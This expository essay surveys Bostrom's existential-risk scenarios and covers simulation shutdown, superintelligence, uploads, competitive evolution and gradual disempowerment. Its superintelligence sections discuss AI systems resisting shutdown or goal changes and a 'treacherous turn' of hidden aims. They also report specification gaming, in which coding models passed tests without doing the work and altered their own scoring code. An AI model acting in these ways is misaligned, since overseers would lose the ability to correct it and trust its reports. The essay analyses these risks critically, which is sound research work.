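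The simulation argument cannot fully support both early extinction and simulation shutdown as risks. The more confident someone is that civilizations die out early, the less confident she can be that she is in a simulation, and so the less reason she has to count shutdown as a separate danger.

### What might prompt a shutdown

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom says only that simulators might shut down our simulation because of something we did or for reasons of their own. He had been more specific in March 2001, after Hanson joked on a mailing list that people who want rich descendants should hope they are living in a simulation. Bostrom (2001) replied that simulators would probably often end simulations that came to need a lot of computing power, which would happen when the inhabitants became posthuman. He thought the best outcome was that posthumans exist but hardly ever run simulations.

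Every computation inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' own machines. Simulating a world of farmers takes little computing power beyond what their minds and surroundings require, but simulating a world full of advanced computers takes much more. If the simulators would shut down a simulation for using too much computing power, humanity would be in most danger just as it was about to succeed.

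Greene thinks the greatest danger comes from simulations within simulations. If every civilization ran a thousand, there would be a million at the second level and a billion at the third. Programmers today usually stop a runaway program. Simulators could instead alter the simulated world so that its computers failed or its people lost interest, but this would spoil the results if they were studying, for example, what caused the First World War. They might therefore end each simulation shortly before its inhabitants started their own.

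Greene illustrates the resulting dilemma with Margaret, a computer scientist who has written a program to simulate millions of versions of her own past. To prevent endless nesting, the program ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Running the program is worth 1 to her if she is real and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. If she decides to run it, the real Margaret probably decided the same, so she is almost certainly one of the millions of copies. If she is 99.9 per cent confident of this, the expected value of running it is

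0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (−1) = −0.998.

Evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it is evidence for, therefore implies that she should not run the program. Causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it would bring about, may give her no stable answer, because the program looks more dangerous the more confident she is that she will run it.

If Margaret refuses for reasons that the real Margaret would share, she can infer that the real Margaret refused too, and that she herself is probably the real one. Greene applies this to whole civilizations. If fear of shutdown stops them from running ancestor simulations, we are probably not in one. But the fear would have to deter nearly every posthuman civilization. If one civilization in ten became posthuman, and those that ran simulations ran a million each, simulated people would outnumber unsimulated ones unless fewer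 than one posthuman civilization in 100,000 ran them.

Simulators might also object to being discovered. In 2012 physicists led by Martin Savage proposed searching high-energy cosmic rays for signs that space is a grid, as it might be in a simulation. Greene compares such tests to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. A negative result would prove little, because a good simulation could hide the signs. If physicists did find them, the discovery might change history so much that simulators studying the past would have no more use for us.

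Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) answers a related worry, that discussing the simulation hypothesis could be dangerous. Every civilization probably wonders at some stage whether it is simulated, including the one the simulators are trying to reproduce, so they would expect the discussion. This argument is weaker for an experiment that correctly showed we are simulated, because the original civilization could not have obtained that result if it was unsimulated. But a faulty experiment could still convince an unsimulated society that it was simulated, and simulators might want to know what would happen next. Most people's work, families and politics might change little after such a result.

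Causes of shutdown outside the simulation are the hardest to assess. The simulators might lose interest, run out of money or suffer a disaster of their own, and none of these would give any warning inside the simulation.

### Whether anyone could act on it

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson (2001) asked how people should behave if they might be simulated. He reasoned from the simulations people make now and thought the vast majority of simulations might be for entertainment. He imagined a simulated party at the turn of the millennium, created so that one visitor from the future could attend. The simulation might last one night and include only the people in the building and a few they can see outside. A guest who knew this would have no reason to save for retirement and should try to keep the visitor from getting bored.

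Hanson concluded that people who might be simulated should live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining and keep the famous people around them happy. He thought they should also make their world look as if it will eventually produce rich descendants, since simulators would tend to prefer worlds like their own past.

Some of this advice conflicts, so a precaution against one kind of simulator could provoke another. Hanson suggests that drama, including violence, might hold the simulators' interest, but also that they might reward praiseworthy lives. He thinks simulations might end if too many people became confident that they were in one, but that too little discussion could also be a problem if the simulators' ancestors had discussed the idea a lot.

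Greene's advice is easier to follow. He advises people not to create ancestor simulations, and asks physicists to have a reason beyond curiosity for testing the simulation hypothesis. He denies that this is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason to believe in God, because the loss he describes is finite and depends on an estimated probability. That answers the objection about infinity, but his advice still assumes that simulators are more likely to punish discovery than to reward it.

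Bostrom held that a risk's seriousness depends partly on whether people can change its probability. If so, shutdown is a minor item on the list, however likely it is. Hanson's advice to live for today would also weaken the case for reducing the other risks, because a world that is likely to end soon has less future to protect.

### Objections to the probabilities

In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson argues against the indifference principle. Suppose 90 per cent of people like us are simulated, and a woman remembers an evening so peculiar that almost nobody else has had one like it. He defines a "suman" as either a human who had such an evening or a simulated person who did not. Since almost nobody had one, about 90 per cent of people are sumans. Indifference would make the woman 90 per cent confident that she is simulated and about 90 per cent confident that she is a suman. But she knows that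 she had the evening, so she is a suman only if she is human, and she cannot be about 90 per cent confident both that she is human and that she is simulated.

Weatherson argues against the obvious answer that the principle should not apply to "suman" because it is an artificial category. He replies that no formal rule excludes "suman" without also excluding "simulated", and that ordinary evidence should bear most on natural categories such as "human". He also doubts that simulated and real people have the same evidence. If the woman's evidence includes light striking her eyes, a simulated person lacks that evidence because they have no eyes.

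Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to both points. According to Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, Bostrom agreed that the principle applies only to what people should believe before they consider their particular evidence. That leaves a dispute over whether this evidence favours being real rather than simulated. Someone who thinks the evidence consists only of how things seem will side with Bostrom, because things seem the same in both cases.

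Birch argues that Bostrom is selective, without good reason, about which evidence he trusts. Bostrom relies on physical evidence about computers to show that N could be huge. But the indifference principle applies only if people have no good evidence that they have real hands, and it is odd to be surer about the limits of computing than about one's own hands. If we are simulated, the simulators' physics may be unlike the physics we observe, and they might need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate one person.

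Bostrom could claim only that if we are not simulated, our physics is reliable and nearly everyone like us is simulated. This seems to be enough, since either we are simulated or nearly everyone like us is. Birch argues that it isn't, because someone with no reason to think she is not simulated has no reason to trust the physics, while someone with such a reason has evidence against being simulated and so shouldn't use the indifference principle.

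Doubt that simulated minds are possible is a weaker objection. If computers cannot be conscious, no conscious being is a program, but someone who thinks there is an even chance of this should only roughly halve her confidence that she is simulated. Dainton (2002) argues in *Innocence Lost* that the danger might remain even if computers cannot be conscious, since simulators might, for example, feed false experiences to living brains.

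Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Thomas. He thinks simulation scenarios are less probable than ordinary ones before we consider any evidence, and that our evidence fits them less well. Someone who started with odds of ten to one against being simulated, and thought her evidence ten times as likely if she was not simulated, would end with odds of a hundred to one against.

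The second factor is even less certain. If the chance that we are simulated is one in three, and the chance that our simulation ends this century is one in ten, the risk is about 3 per cent. If the chance of it ending this century is one in a million, the risk is one in three million. We cannot observe anything that would show which figure is closer to the truth. Our survival so far is weak evidence, for the reason Leslie gave about past disasters. Estimates based on the resources a simulation needs also assume that simulators face limits like ours, which is the kind of inference that Birch questions.

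### What it would take to strike the entry

Shutdown may not fit Bostrom's definition of a bang, the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth. People who run an ancestor simulation have ancestors like us, so they would come from the original Earth, and they would still exist after switching us off. Shutdown counts as a bang only if "Earth" means our simulated Earth. Greene mentions the view that shutdown would be less bad than ordinary extinction because conscious life would continue elsewhere, but points out that it may also continue elsewhere after ordinary extinction if the universe is infinite.

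In 2013 Bostrom put the risk from simulators under subsequent ruination, which covers only disasters after technological maturity. If simulators shut down a simulation because it uses too many resources, they would probably do so before maturity, and the shutdown would count as human extinction.

To remove shutdown from the list, a critic would have to show that our evidence makes simulation very improbable, as Schwarz tries to do, that simulators would almost never end a simulation like ours, or that almost no civilization becomes posthuman. The last of these would be worse news than the risk of shutdown. Showing that Bostrom's argument is inconclusive would not be enough. Weatherson, for example, claims only that a person may reasonably be confident that she is human, which leaves others free to doubt it.

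Ranking shutdown third requires showing that it is more likely to end humanity than an engineered pathogen or a badly programmed superintelligence, not just that no one has refuted it. Neither Bostrom nor his critics have found a way to estimate how often simulators shut down their simulations.

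## Misprogrammed superintelligence, uploads and rule by a few

Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs. People could avoid this danger, unlike the shutdown of a simulation, which he ranked third, because they would have to build the machine themselves. Three of his shrieks are closely related to it: a flawed superintelligence, a transcending upload and a repressive global regime. In all four scenarios, one mind or a small group becomes powerful enough to overrule everyone else, but they differ in how this happens and what then goes wrong.

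### What each scenario requires

Two of the scenarios begin with people giving a superintelligence faulty goals. In the bang, Bostrom assumes the machine's intellectual advantage gives it the power to annihilate humankind. In the shriek, the machine takes over and imposes its goals on a posthuman world.

The upload scenario requires uploads to arrive before machines of human-level intelligence. An enhanced upload might then improve itself repeatedly, as Good had imagined a machine doing. If this happened suddenly, one upload could far surpass everyone else, invent new technologies and stop others from uploading. The upload's selfish motives are enough to produce this outcome without a programming mistake.

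The repressive regime could also arise without a programming mistake. Bostrom suggested that a few people could form such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

| Scenario | Sudden gains in ability | Decisive power | Goal error that nobody can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly programmed superintelligence (bang) | Would help, but not essential | Needed, including the means to kill everyone | Needed |
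| Flawed superintelligence (shriek) | Would help, but not essential | Needed, and must last | Needed |
| Transcending upload (shriek) | Needed, so that nobody else catches up | Needed, and must last | Not needed |
| Repressive regime (shriek) | Needed only if it depends on controlling the first superintelligence | Needed, and must last | Not needed |

Bostrom gave no reason for dismissing Warwick's scenario of a war between people and robots of roughly human ability, but such robots would lack the intellectual advantage that Bostrom's own scenarios depend on.

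### A means mistaken for an end

Bostrom's calculating machine consumes the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, killing the person who posed it. Its programmers mistakenly turned a subgoal, something people want for the sake of something else, into a supergoal, which the machine pursues for its own sake.

Yudkowsky analysed the same kind of case in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a later version of the work Bostrom cited. In his example, a machine dismantles the solar system to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He describes two ways this could happen. The machine might have the right supergoal, such as serving people, but fail to foresee that dismantling the solar system would kill them. Or its programmers might make solving the problem the supergoal, which is the mistake Bostrom describes.

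Yudkowsky was not very worried about a failure of foresight. He thought a machine able to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to notice the harm, and that many smaller mistakes would appear in the laboratory first. He said it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to make solving the problem the machine's supergoal. That would leave out the reason for wanting a proof, and in his view a proof is worth little with no one to read it and certainly not worth six billion lives. But he added that people who worry about controlling machines often propose subtler versions of this mistake, because they think a fixed command is safer than letting the machine interpret a command in light of why it was given.

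His confidence that a clever machine would notice the harm is reassuring only if the machine already cares about people. If its supergoal is wrong, greater intelligence will make it better at achieving that goal. To correct the goal, people would have to notice the error while they could still change the machine, and later writers gave reasons to think it might resist the change.

### Why a harmless goal may not be safe

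Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals unless designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. His example is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, even without a violent goal, because it can't win games if it is off.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into two claims. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its possible final goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. The thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones people are likely to build.

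Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems tend towards ethical behaviour, which would make highly capable machines less threatening. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being who understood them, but he thinks a machine could be an excellent planner without being able to understand them fully. His reply shows that a dangerous machine is possible, but Waser could still be right that most of the machines people build will not be dangerous.

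The other claim, which Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals. An agent with plans for the future is usually more likely to fulfill them if it still exists and still has the same aims. It therefore has a reason to avoid destruction and to stop anyone from changing its final goals, even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue a goal without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

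Yudkowsky had already described such "convergent subgoals" and explained why a machine might consume a whole solar system for extra computing power that improved its results only slightly. A machine that places no value on leaving the planets as they are has no reason to forgo the gain. He did not think this made safe machines impossible. A machine built to shut itself down would not try to survive, and one whose only goal was to be the first to prove a theorem would have no reason to keep itself running afterwards.

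These arguments do not require the blunder in Bostrom's 2002 example. A goal that its makers chose carefully and thought harmless could lead to the same result if it left out enough of what people value. The machine would still have to plan consistently towards its goal and be able to gain enough power to resist people.

Even such a machine would not always have a reason to resist being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the condition as a comparison:

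V(continue) > V(stop).

Each V is the expected value of a course of action, with its drawbacks counted, by the standard the system uses to choose. Suppose a system's only goal is to complete a task, and it has a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running. It has a reason to keep running if its operators would abandon the task after stopping it, but a reason to let them stop it if they would replace it with a system that has a 95 per cent chance of success.

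Mathematical work supports part of the argument. In 2021 Turner and colleagues studied Markov decision processes, which model sequences of choices in an uncertain environment. They found that, under certain assumptions, the best strategies tend to keep options open or increase control over what happens later. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these results concern ideal strategies and do not show that every trained system will seek power, since a trained system may not follow the ideal strategy or even recognize the incentive.

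### Goals that nobody programmed

The 2002 scenario assumes that people directly give a machine its goals. Developers now train systems instead, often by rewarding behaviour that scores well. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe two ways this can go wrong. In specification gaming, the system finds a way to satisfy the stated objective without doing what people intended. In goal misgeneralization, it learns an aim that fits the training examples but differs from the intended one. For example, a robot trained to fetch tools that were all red might learn to fetch any red object.

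Specification gaming involves a faulty instruction or score, as Bostrom's example does. In goal misgeneralization, a system can learn the wrong aim even when its instructions are correct. This error is harder to find because rereading the instructions won't reveal it. Grey and Segerie also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears to share its developers' aims during training and reveals different ones once it is capable enough.

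There is good evidence for specification gaming. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that their coding models sometimes made a program pass its tests without doing the work the tests were meant to check. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported the same year that models had altered the code used to score them. When asked, one of the models acknowledged that its user had not intended this. This supports the view that a model can understand what people want without acting on it.

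These cases show that a system can pursue a proxy, meaning a measurable substitute for the intended goal, but not that it has a lasting goal of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating the training objective, the user's instructions and the system's behaviour as the same thing. A model that learned to exploit one kind of test might have only a habit that works in similar situations, whereas the arguments about self-preservation assume an agent that plans towards a stable goal. Sienicki and Sienicki add that evidence of specification errors can establish a particular kind of failure but not, by itself, the probability of extinction.

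Uploads avoid some of these difficulties because they begin with human motives. Bostrom thought an upload might keep some of those motives even after becoming superintelligent, but cautioned that uploading or later enhancements could corrupt them. An upload that kept its human motives could still be dangerous, since one person's motives could be as bad as those of Torres's religious extremist.

### How fast, and how decisive

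Sudden gains matter because they could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Suppose two minds start with equal ability, but one begins improving itself six months before the other. Each takes a year to double its ability, and each further doubling takes half as long as the last. The leader will complete its fifth doubling just before the end of its second year, when its rival will have completed only one. The leader will then be 32/2, or 16, times as capable.

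Whether one mind could far surpass all others depends on whether improvements become easier or harder as it gets smarter. If every doubling in capability takes a year, the leader will never be more than twice as capable as a rival one year behind. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the last, ten doublings will take 1,023 years. In 2002 Bostrom described the case in which progress accelerates as imaginable but gave no evidence that it was likely.

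A sceptic can therefore accept that machines will help design better machines and still doubt that one of them will suddenly take over. Improvements may require experiments, chips and electricity, which take time however clever the designer is. Rivals may also copy the improvements or use their own machines to resist.

Superior ability is also different from power. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a system might excel at mathematics, science or software engineering yet have little influence outside the setting where people use it. Its influence depends too on how much it can do without approval, which tools and institutions it can reach, how long it can keep operating and how well it plans. An upload that designed a superb weapon, for example, would still need someone or something to build it.

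This objection is weaker if people choose to connect machines to important systems. A less capable machine with wide access could do more damage than a more capable one without it, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a single action could have lasting consequences. The objection is strongest against the bang, which requires killing everyone, whereas the shrieks require only lasting control over people. Killing everyone takes more than defeating governments, because people live in many places and some could survive the loss of modern institutions.

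### Rule by a few

Rule by a few depends less on technical failure than Bostrom's other three scenarios do. Better control over a machine's goals would protect people from a flawed superintelligence, but it would also give a small group a more obedient tool. If that group had intolerant values, a machine that always obeyed could be worse than one that sometimes refused.

Ordinary dictatorships can end when a ruler dies, supporters quarrel or soldiers change sides. A superintelligence would not age, and it could replace many of the people whose loyalty a dictator needs. Bostrom's argument about preserving goals gives another reason to expect a regime that relied on a superintelligence to last. If the founders later regretted their choices and tried to change the machine's goals, it might have a reason to stop them.

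Bostrom lists several reasons an agent might still change its final goals. For example, it might adopt a goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it enough to make deals. This would be less likely to moderate the goals of a world regime, which would have no equals to bargain with.

A few people could also gain great power without a superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how surveillance, prediction, persuasion and automated decisions could increase the influence of whoever controls them, even if the machines never act on their own. Spreading these abilities widely would reduce this danger but make dangerous uses harder to monitor. They do not think concentrated power alone would make the loss of freedom permanent. Someone who predicts a permanent regime must also explain why elections, courts, rebellion and outside pressure would all fail.

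Grey and Segerie count extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among the existential risks from AI. This broadly agrees with Bostrom's definition, since all three could permanently destroy humanity's potential.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki drop most of the premises of Bostrom's scenarios. They do not assume that a system is conscious, hostile or superintelligent, or that a single machine takes over. Besides machines with misdirected goals, they consider harmful use by people, failures within organizations, and competition that pushes developers to neglect safety. When someone misuses a machine, it may do exactly what that person asks.

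They distinguish three possible outcomes: the extinction of *Homo sapiens*, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. For outcomes that begin with a catastrophe, they describe a sequence in which the harm spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and recovery becomes impossible. They ask for separate evidence for each step, so evidence that a machine has caused serious harm is not enough to show that humanity could not recover.

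Their division of the probability can be written as

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe).

Q is the probability of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after a civilization-scale catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but if the chance of such a catastrophe were 10 per cent and Q were 95 per cent, that part of the risk would be 0.5 per cent. A further 2 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe would bring the total to 2.5 per cent. Someone who studied only sudden disasters would then miss four-fifths of the risk.

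The gradual path begins when people delegate decisions to machines because the machines appear to decide better. Each transfer of authority might be reasonable, but together the transfers could weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions or change course. If people eventually had no realistic way to regain control, they could be permanently disempowered even if they were prosperous. This resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, since no single event has to be decisive.

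People already rely on experts and machines without losing the ability to replace them, so delegation by itself is not a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think anyone who claims that disempowerment would be permanent must explain why people could never regain control. They also say that deciding whether such a loss is existential involves judging which forms of influence matter.

Bostrom defines a shriek without reference to who is in charge. If a friendly superintelligence governed forever and let people flourish in many different ways, he could count this as an okay outcome. Someone who thinks a good future must be one people can still change could regard the same world as an existential catastrophe.

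## Would competition wear away what people value?

Competition could eliminate most of what people value without anyone taking over the world. In the first whimper on Bostrom's list, many independent agents compete, and those that spend least on play, art or friendship slowly come to own nearly everything, though nobody chooses this result. Bostrom thought the danger should weigh heavily in long-term strategy. He set out the argument in the appendix to the 2002 paper and discussed it more fully in a companion paper, "The Future of Human Evolution".

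### The argument in the appendix

The eleven steps of the appendix reduce to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution does not always lead to more complex life. It did so on Earth, but only complex beings could notice, so this one case is weak evidence.
2. Human evolution looks slow because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Uploads and intelligent machines could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources, and could redesign themselves as soon as they foresaw which traits would succeed.
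3. The activities that pay best in a posthuman world may not be the ones people value. Agents who spend some of their resources on unproductive activities, whom Bostrom calls hobbyists, would then lose ground to agents who do not.
4. Hobbyists may be able to keep up only if society steers evolution in their favour, for example by taxing everyone else.
5. Such steering fails if some societies refuse to take part, because they will outgrow the rest. It may therefore require a singleton.

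Bostrom concludes that an evolutionary whimper may result if no singleton forms and competition does not happen to reward the activities people value.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Play evolved in humans and other primates, presumably because it was useful, and people now value it. Competition can therefore produce things worth having, but nothing guarantees that it will continue to do so. Bostrom adds that the most successful activities of the future might not involve any consciousness. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi suggests that digital workers might evolve to enjoy their work more or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Either change could raise output, but a world of frightened workers would be much worse.

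### Losing ground and dying out

Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can lose a competition. Its holdings can grow while its share of all resources shrinks, or its holdings can shrink until the group dies out. Which happens depends largely on property rights.

Suppose hobbyists and pure producers start with equal holdings. The producers reinvest everything and grow by 10 per cent a period. The hobbyists spend a tenth of their gains on hobbies and grow by 9 per cent. After n periods, the hobbyists' share of the total is

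1.09ⁿ / (1.09ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ).

This comes to about 29 per cent after 100 periods and 1 per cent after 500. But if nobody can seize their property, the hobbyists keep getting richer, and after 100 periods they own about 5,500 times what they started with.

Bostrom says a loss of share could be a whimper if it wasted enough potential. Greaves's measure makes this more exact. Suppose people had expected the two groups to keep equal shares forever, and the value of the future were proportional to the hobbyists' share. A fall from 50 to 29 per cent would destroy about 43 per cent of expected value, which would not be an existential catastrophe even if the threshold were half. A fall to 1 per cent would destroy 98 per cent. Whether the process was an existential catastrophe could therefore depend on how long it continued.

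A modest tax would keep the two groups' shares equal. In one period, equal holdings of 1 would grow to 1.10 for the producers and 1.09 for the hobbyists. Transferring 0.005, or 5 per cent of the producers' gains, would leave each group with 1.095. But a neighbouring society of untaxed producers would still grow by 10 per cent per period. If the two societies started out the same size, the taxed one would have only about 9 per cent of their combined holdings after 500 periods.

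The hobbyists would do much worse if producers could seize territory. If their holdings grew by 9 per cent each period and they then lost a tenth to seizure, their holdings would change by a factor of 1.09 × 0.90 = 0.981. After 500 periods, they would have less than a ten-thousandth of what they started with. Their holdings would shrink at any rate of seizure above about 8.3 per cent. Bostrom thought property rights would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances.

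Growth at these rates could not last forever. If property were secure when expansion ended, each group would keep its share, so hobbyists would do far better if expansion ended after 100 periods than after 500. If property were not secure, one group could gain only at the other's expense, and even a slow loss of share would mean losing territory.

### The race into space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models how colonists would behave in a race to settle space. In the model, small craft called seeds fly to "oases", such as stars, where they grow colonies that launch more seeds. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights on a frontier moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

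Hanson measures a colony's success by

G = N / A,

where N is the number of seeds it launches and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the journey, on average. Suppose G were greater than 1 at the frontier. The colonists' descendants would be multiplying, and some could give up part of that growth to move faster. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This would continue until G fell to 1, so that each frontier colony founded only one new colony on average.

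At that point, a colony that launched a trillion seeds would expect to lose all but one. Hanson found that a trillion ordinary seeds would do only as well as a million seeds that could penetrate twice as far. If the danger is the same all along the route, a tougher seed making the full journey faces the same risk as an ordinary seed going halfway. Its chance of surviving is therefore one in a million, since 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹². Colonists would have strong reasons to put everything they had into seeds. Those who stopped to build a lasting civilization would fall behind, leaving the frontier to the descendants of the others.

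Hanson compares the race to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Hurried colonists would ignore resources that support only slow growth, which might include most starlight and much of the matter in stars. A second wave of colonists with different preferences could use what was left. Hanson calculates that a second wave starting from the same place at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, since 0.79³ is roughly 0.49. The race might therefore destroy much less than the phrase "burning the cosmic commons" suggests, though Hanson says he did not consider slower waves carefully.

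His model also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to decide who leads it. He calls these assumptions reasonable, but not the only reasonable ones, and says future work should consider property rights and other forms of coordination. Hanson (2008) later wrote that which kinds of descendants prevail depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

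### Competing first and enjoying the results later

Agents who care about art or happiness could compete as hard as pure replicators and pursue their own goals once the race was over. Assadi traces this reply to an argument Carl Shulman made in 2012. A seed would already have to carry a great deal of knowledge about navigation and construction, so instructions to create good lives at the end would add almost nothing to its mass. If the instructions slowed the seed by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years. The gap could not widen forever, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach.

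In the earlier example, hobbyists who postponed their hobbies for 500 periods would grow as fast as the producers and keep half of everything. They would own about 96 times as much as hobbyists who had spent a tenth of their gains throughout. This greatly weakens the third premise, since valuing something unproductive is a disadvantage only for agents who spend resources on it while competing.

The reply requires agents to be patient, and Assadi is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. The agents would also have to be able to defend what they gained. Nobody knows whether the geometry or physics of space will favour defence, but Assadi notes that it might, as remoteness once protected hunter-gatherers on islands that farmers could not reach.

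Long competition might also change what the agents want. Digital agents could protect their values from copying errors by comparing copies, but they could still change those values on purpose to compete better. Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents usually have reason to preserve their final goals, which suggests that they would not. An agent that loved music could work for a million years without playing any and still refuse to stop loving it. The argument does not apply to agents whose goals are vague or unstable, as human goals often are.

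### How hard competition presses

Competition is not always fierce enough to eliminate everything that gives no competitive advantage. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Constitutions and religious practices also last for centuries without being the most advantageous ones possible.

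Competition has nevertheless caused enormous changes that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land. The larger farming populations tended to win fights over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Nobody could have organized worldwide resistance with Stone Age technology. But farming also made possible later civilizations and many things that people now value, so a change that makes life worse at first can eventually have good results.

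Assadi gives two reasons why the present freedom from competitive pressure may not last. First, income per person cannot grow forever if there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed amount of resources, and population growth could then push most people back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes so quickly that competition rarely has time to eliminate practices that are inefficient at any one stage. If progress slowed or stopped, competition could eliminate them, and no later revolution would reverse the result.

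### Alternatives to a singleton

Bostrom wrote that a singleton may be the only way to steer evolution. Assadi lists three conditions that could, in principle, stop competitive pressure from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. The last two would not need a central authority.

In the 1970s, for example, fishers at Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered places. They drew lots for places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They monitored one another and enforced the rules themselves. Countries can sometimes do something similar, as they did when they agreed to restrict ozone-destroying chemicals worldwide.

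Posthuman powers would find it harder to trust one another, because breaking an agreement could bring a permanent advantage. Assadi describes proposals for countries to deposit large sums they would lose if they broke a treaty, or to build robots together that would enforce it. But one party might hide a flaw in the shared machinery. In a 2015 programming contest, competitors had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but was not. The winning program accepted objects containing very little nuclear material as real warheads, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it kept.

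The difference between strong coordination and a singleton is also blurred, since Bostrom's term covers a world federation that no member can leave.

If competition is certain to determine the future when all three conditions are absent, and nothing else ends the process first, then

P(competition determines the future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage).

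The second and third probabilities apply only if the earlier conditions have also failed. Someone who put the three probabilities at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) of an unchosen future. To get below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, they would have to be about 78 per cent confident in each safeguard. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. He also leaves open how good or bad an unchosen future would be, so the result is not the probability of a whimper.

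### The price of a lasting world order

A singleton could become one of the totalitarian regimes in Bostrom's other classes. Assadi notes that a world government that lasted a million years and then split into rival states would have ruled for only a small part of the Earth's remaining habitable lifetime. If that lifetime is a billion years, the government would have ruled for a thousandth of it. A singleton would have to last almost indefinitely to prevent an evolutionary whimper, but that permanence would make its mistakes very hard to correct.

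Suppose an evolutionary whimper has a 21 per cent chance without a singleton, and a permanently bad singleton would be equally harmful. If a singleton would certainly prevent the whimper and did not affect other risks, creating one would make sense only if the chance that it would be permanently bad were below 21 per cent. A singleton that only protected property and collected the 5 per cent tax from the earlier example would need much less power than one that directed everyone's lives, but it would still have to watch for cheating wherever people settled.

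Waiting would let us learn more, but as Bostrom warned, near-term choices might already commit civilization to a whimper. This is most plausible in a race to colonize space, because seeds launched at nearly the speed of light would be hard to catch or tax. Competition on Earth would probably leave more time to respond, unless the winners became strong enough to block any response.

### Competition among AI systems

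Later writers apply similar reasoning to AI systems that people may build long before anyone becomes posthuman. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary. Species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, so AI agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may be more likely to persist. If those agents are also more intelligent than humans, people could lose control of their own future.

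*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits as those that increase AI systems' influence at people's expense. A system would count as selfish if it helped people build more intelligent systems that were harder for people to understand, even if it did not intend to weaken human control.

The comparison with nature is imperfect because people choose which systems to build and use. Farmers have bred animals for docility as well as productivity, and customers may likewise prefer AI systems that are honest and easy to correct. Selection would then favour systems that serve people, but only in qualities that customers can see and are willing to pay for. A company might prefer a cheaper, faster system even if its reasoning is harder to inspect, because other people would bear most of the resulting loss of control.

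Machines could also resist selection better than animals can. Assadi notes that people could restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted. However, a company that kept restoring safer versions could lose business to one that did not, so companies would still need a reason to stop the drift.

### Losing influence without being replaced by a fitter species

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism that does not depend on natural selection among AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human workers and thinkers. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

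If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Companies that insisted on human oversight could lose to faster competitors. People would have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to acquire, and without those skills they would be easier to replace. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would depend less on its citizens' cooperation. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to reverse these changes.

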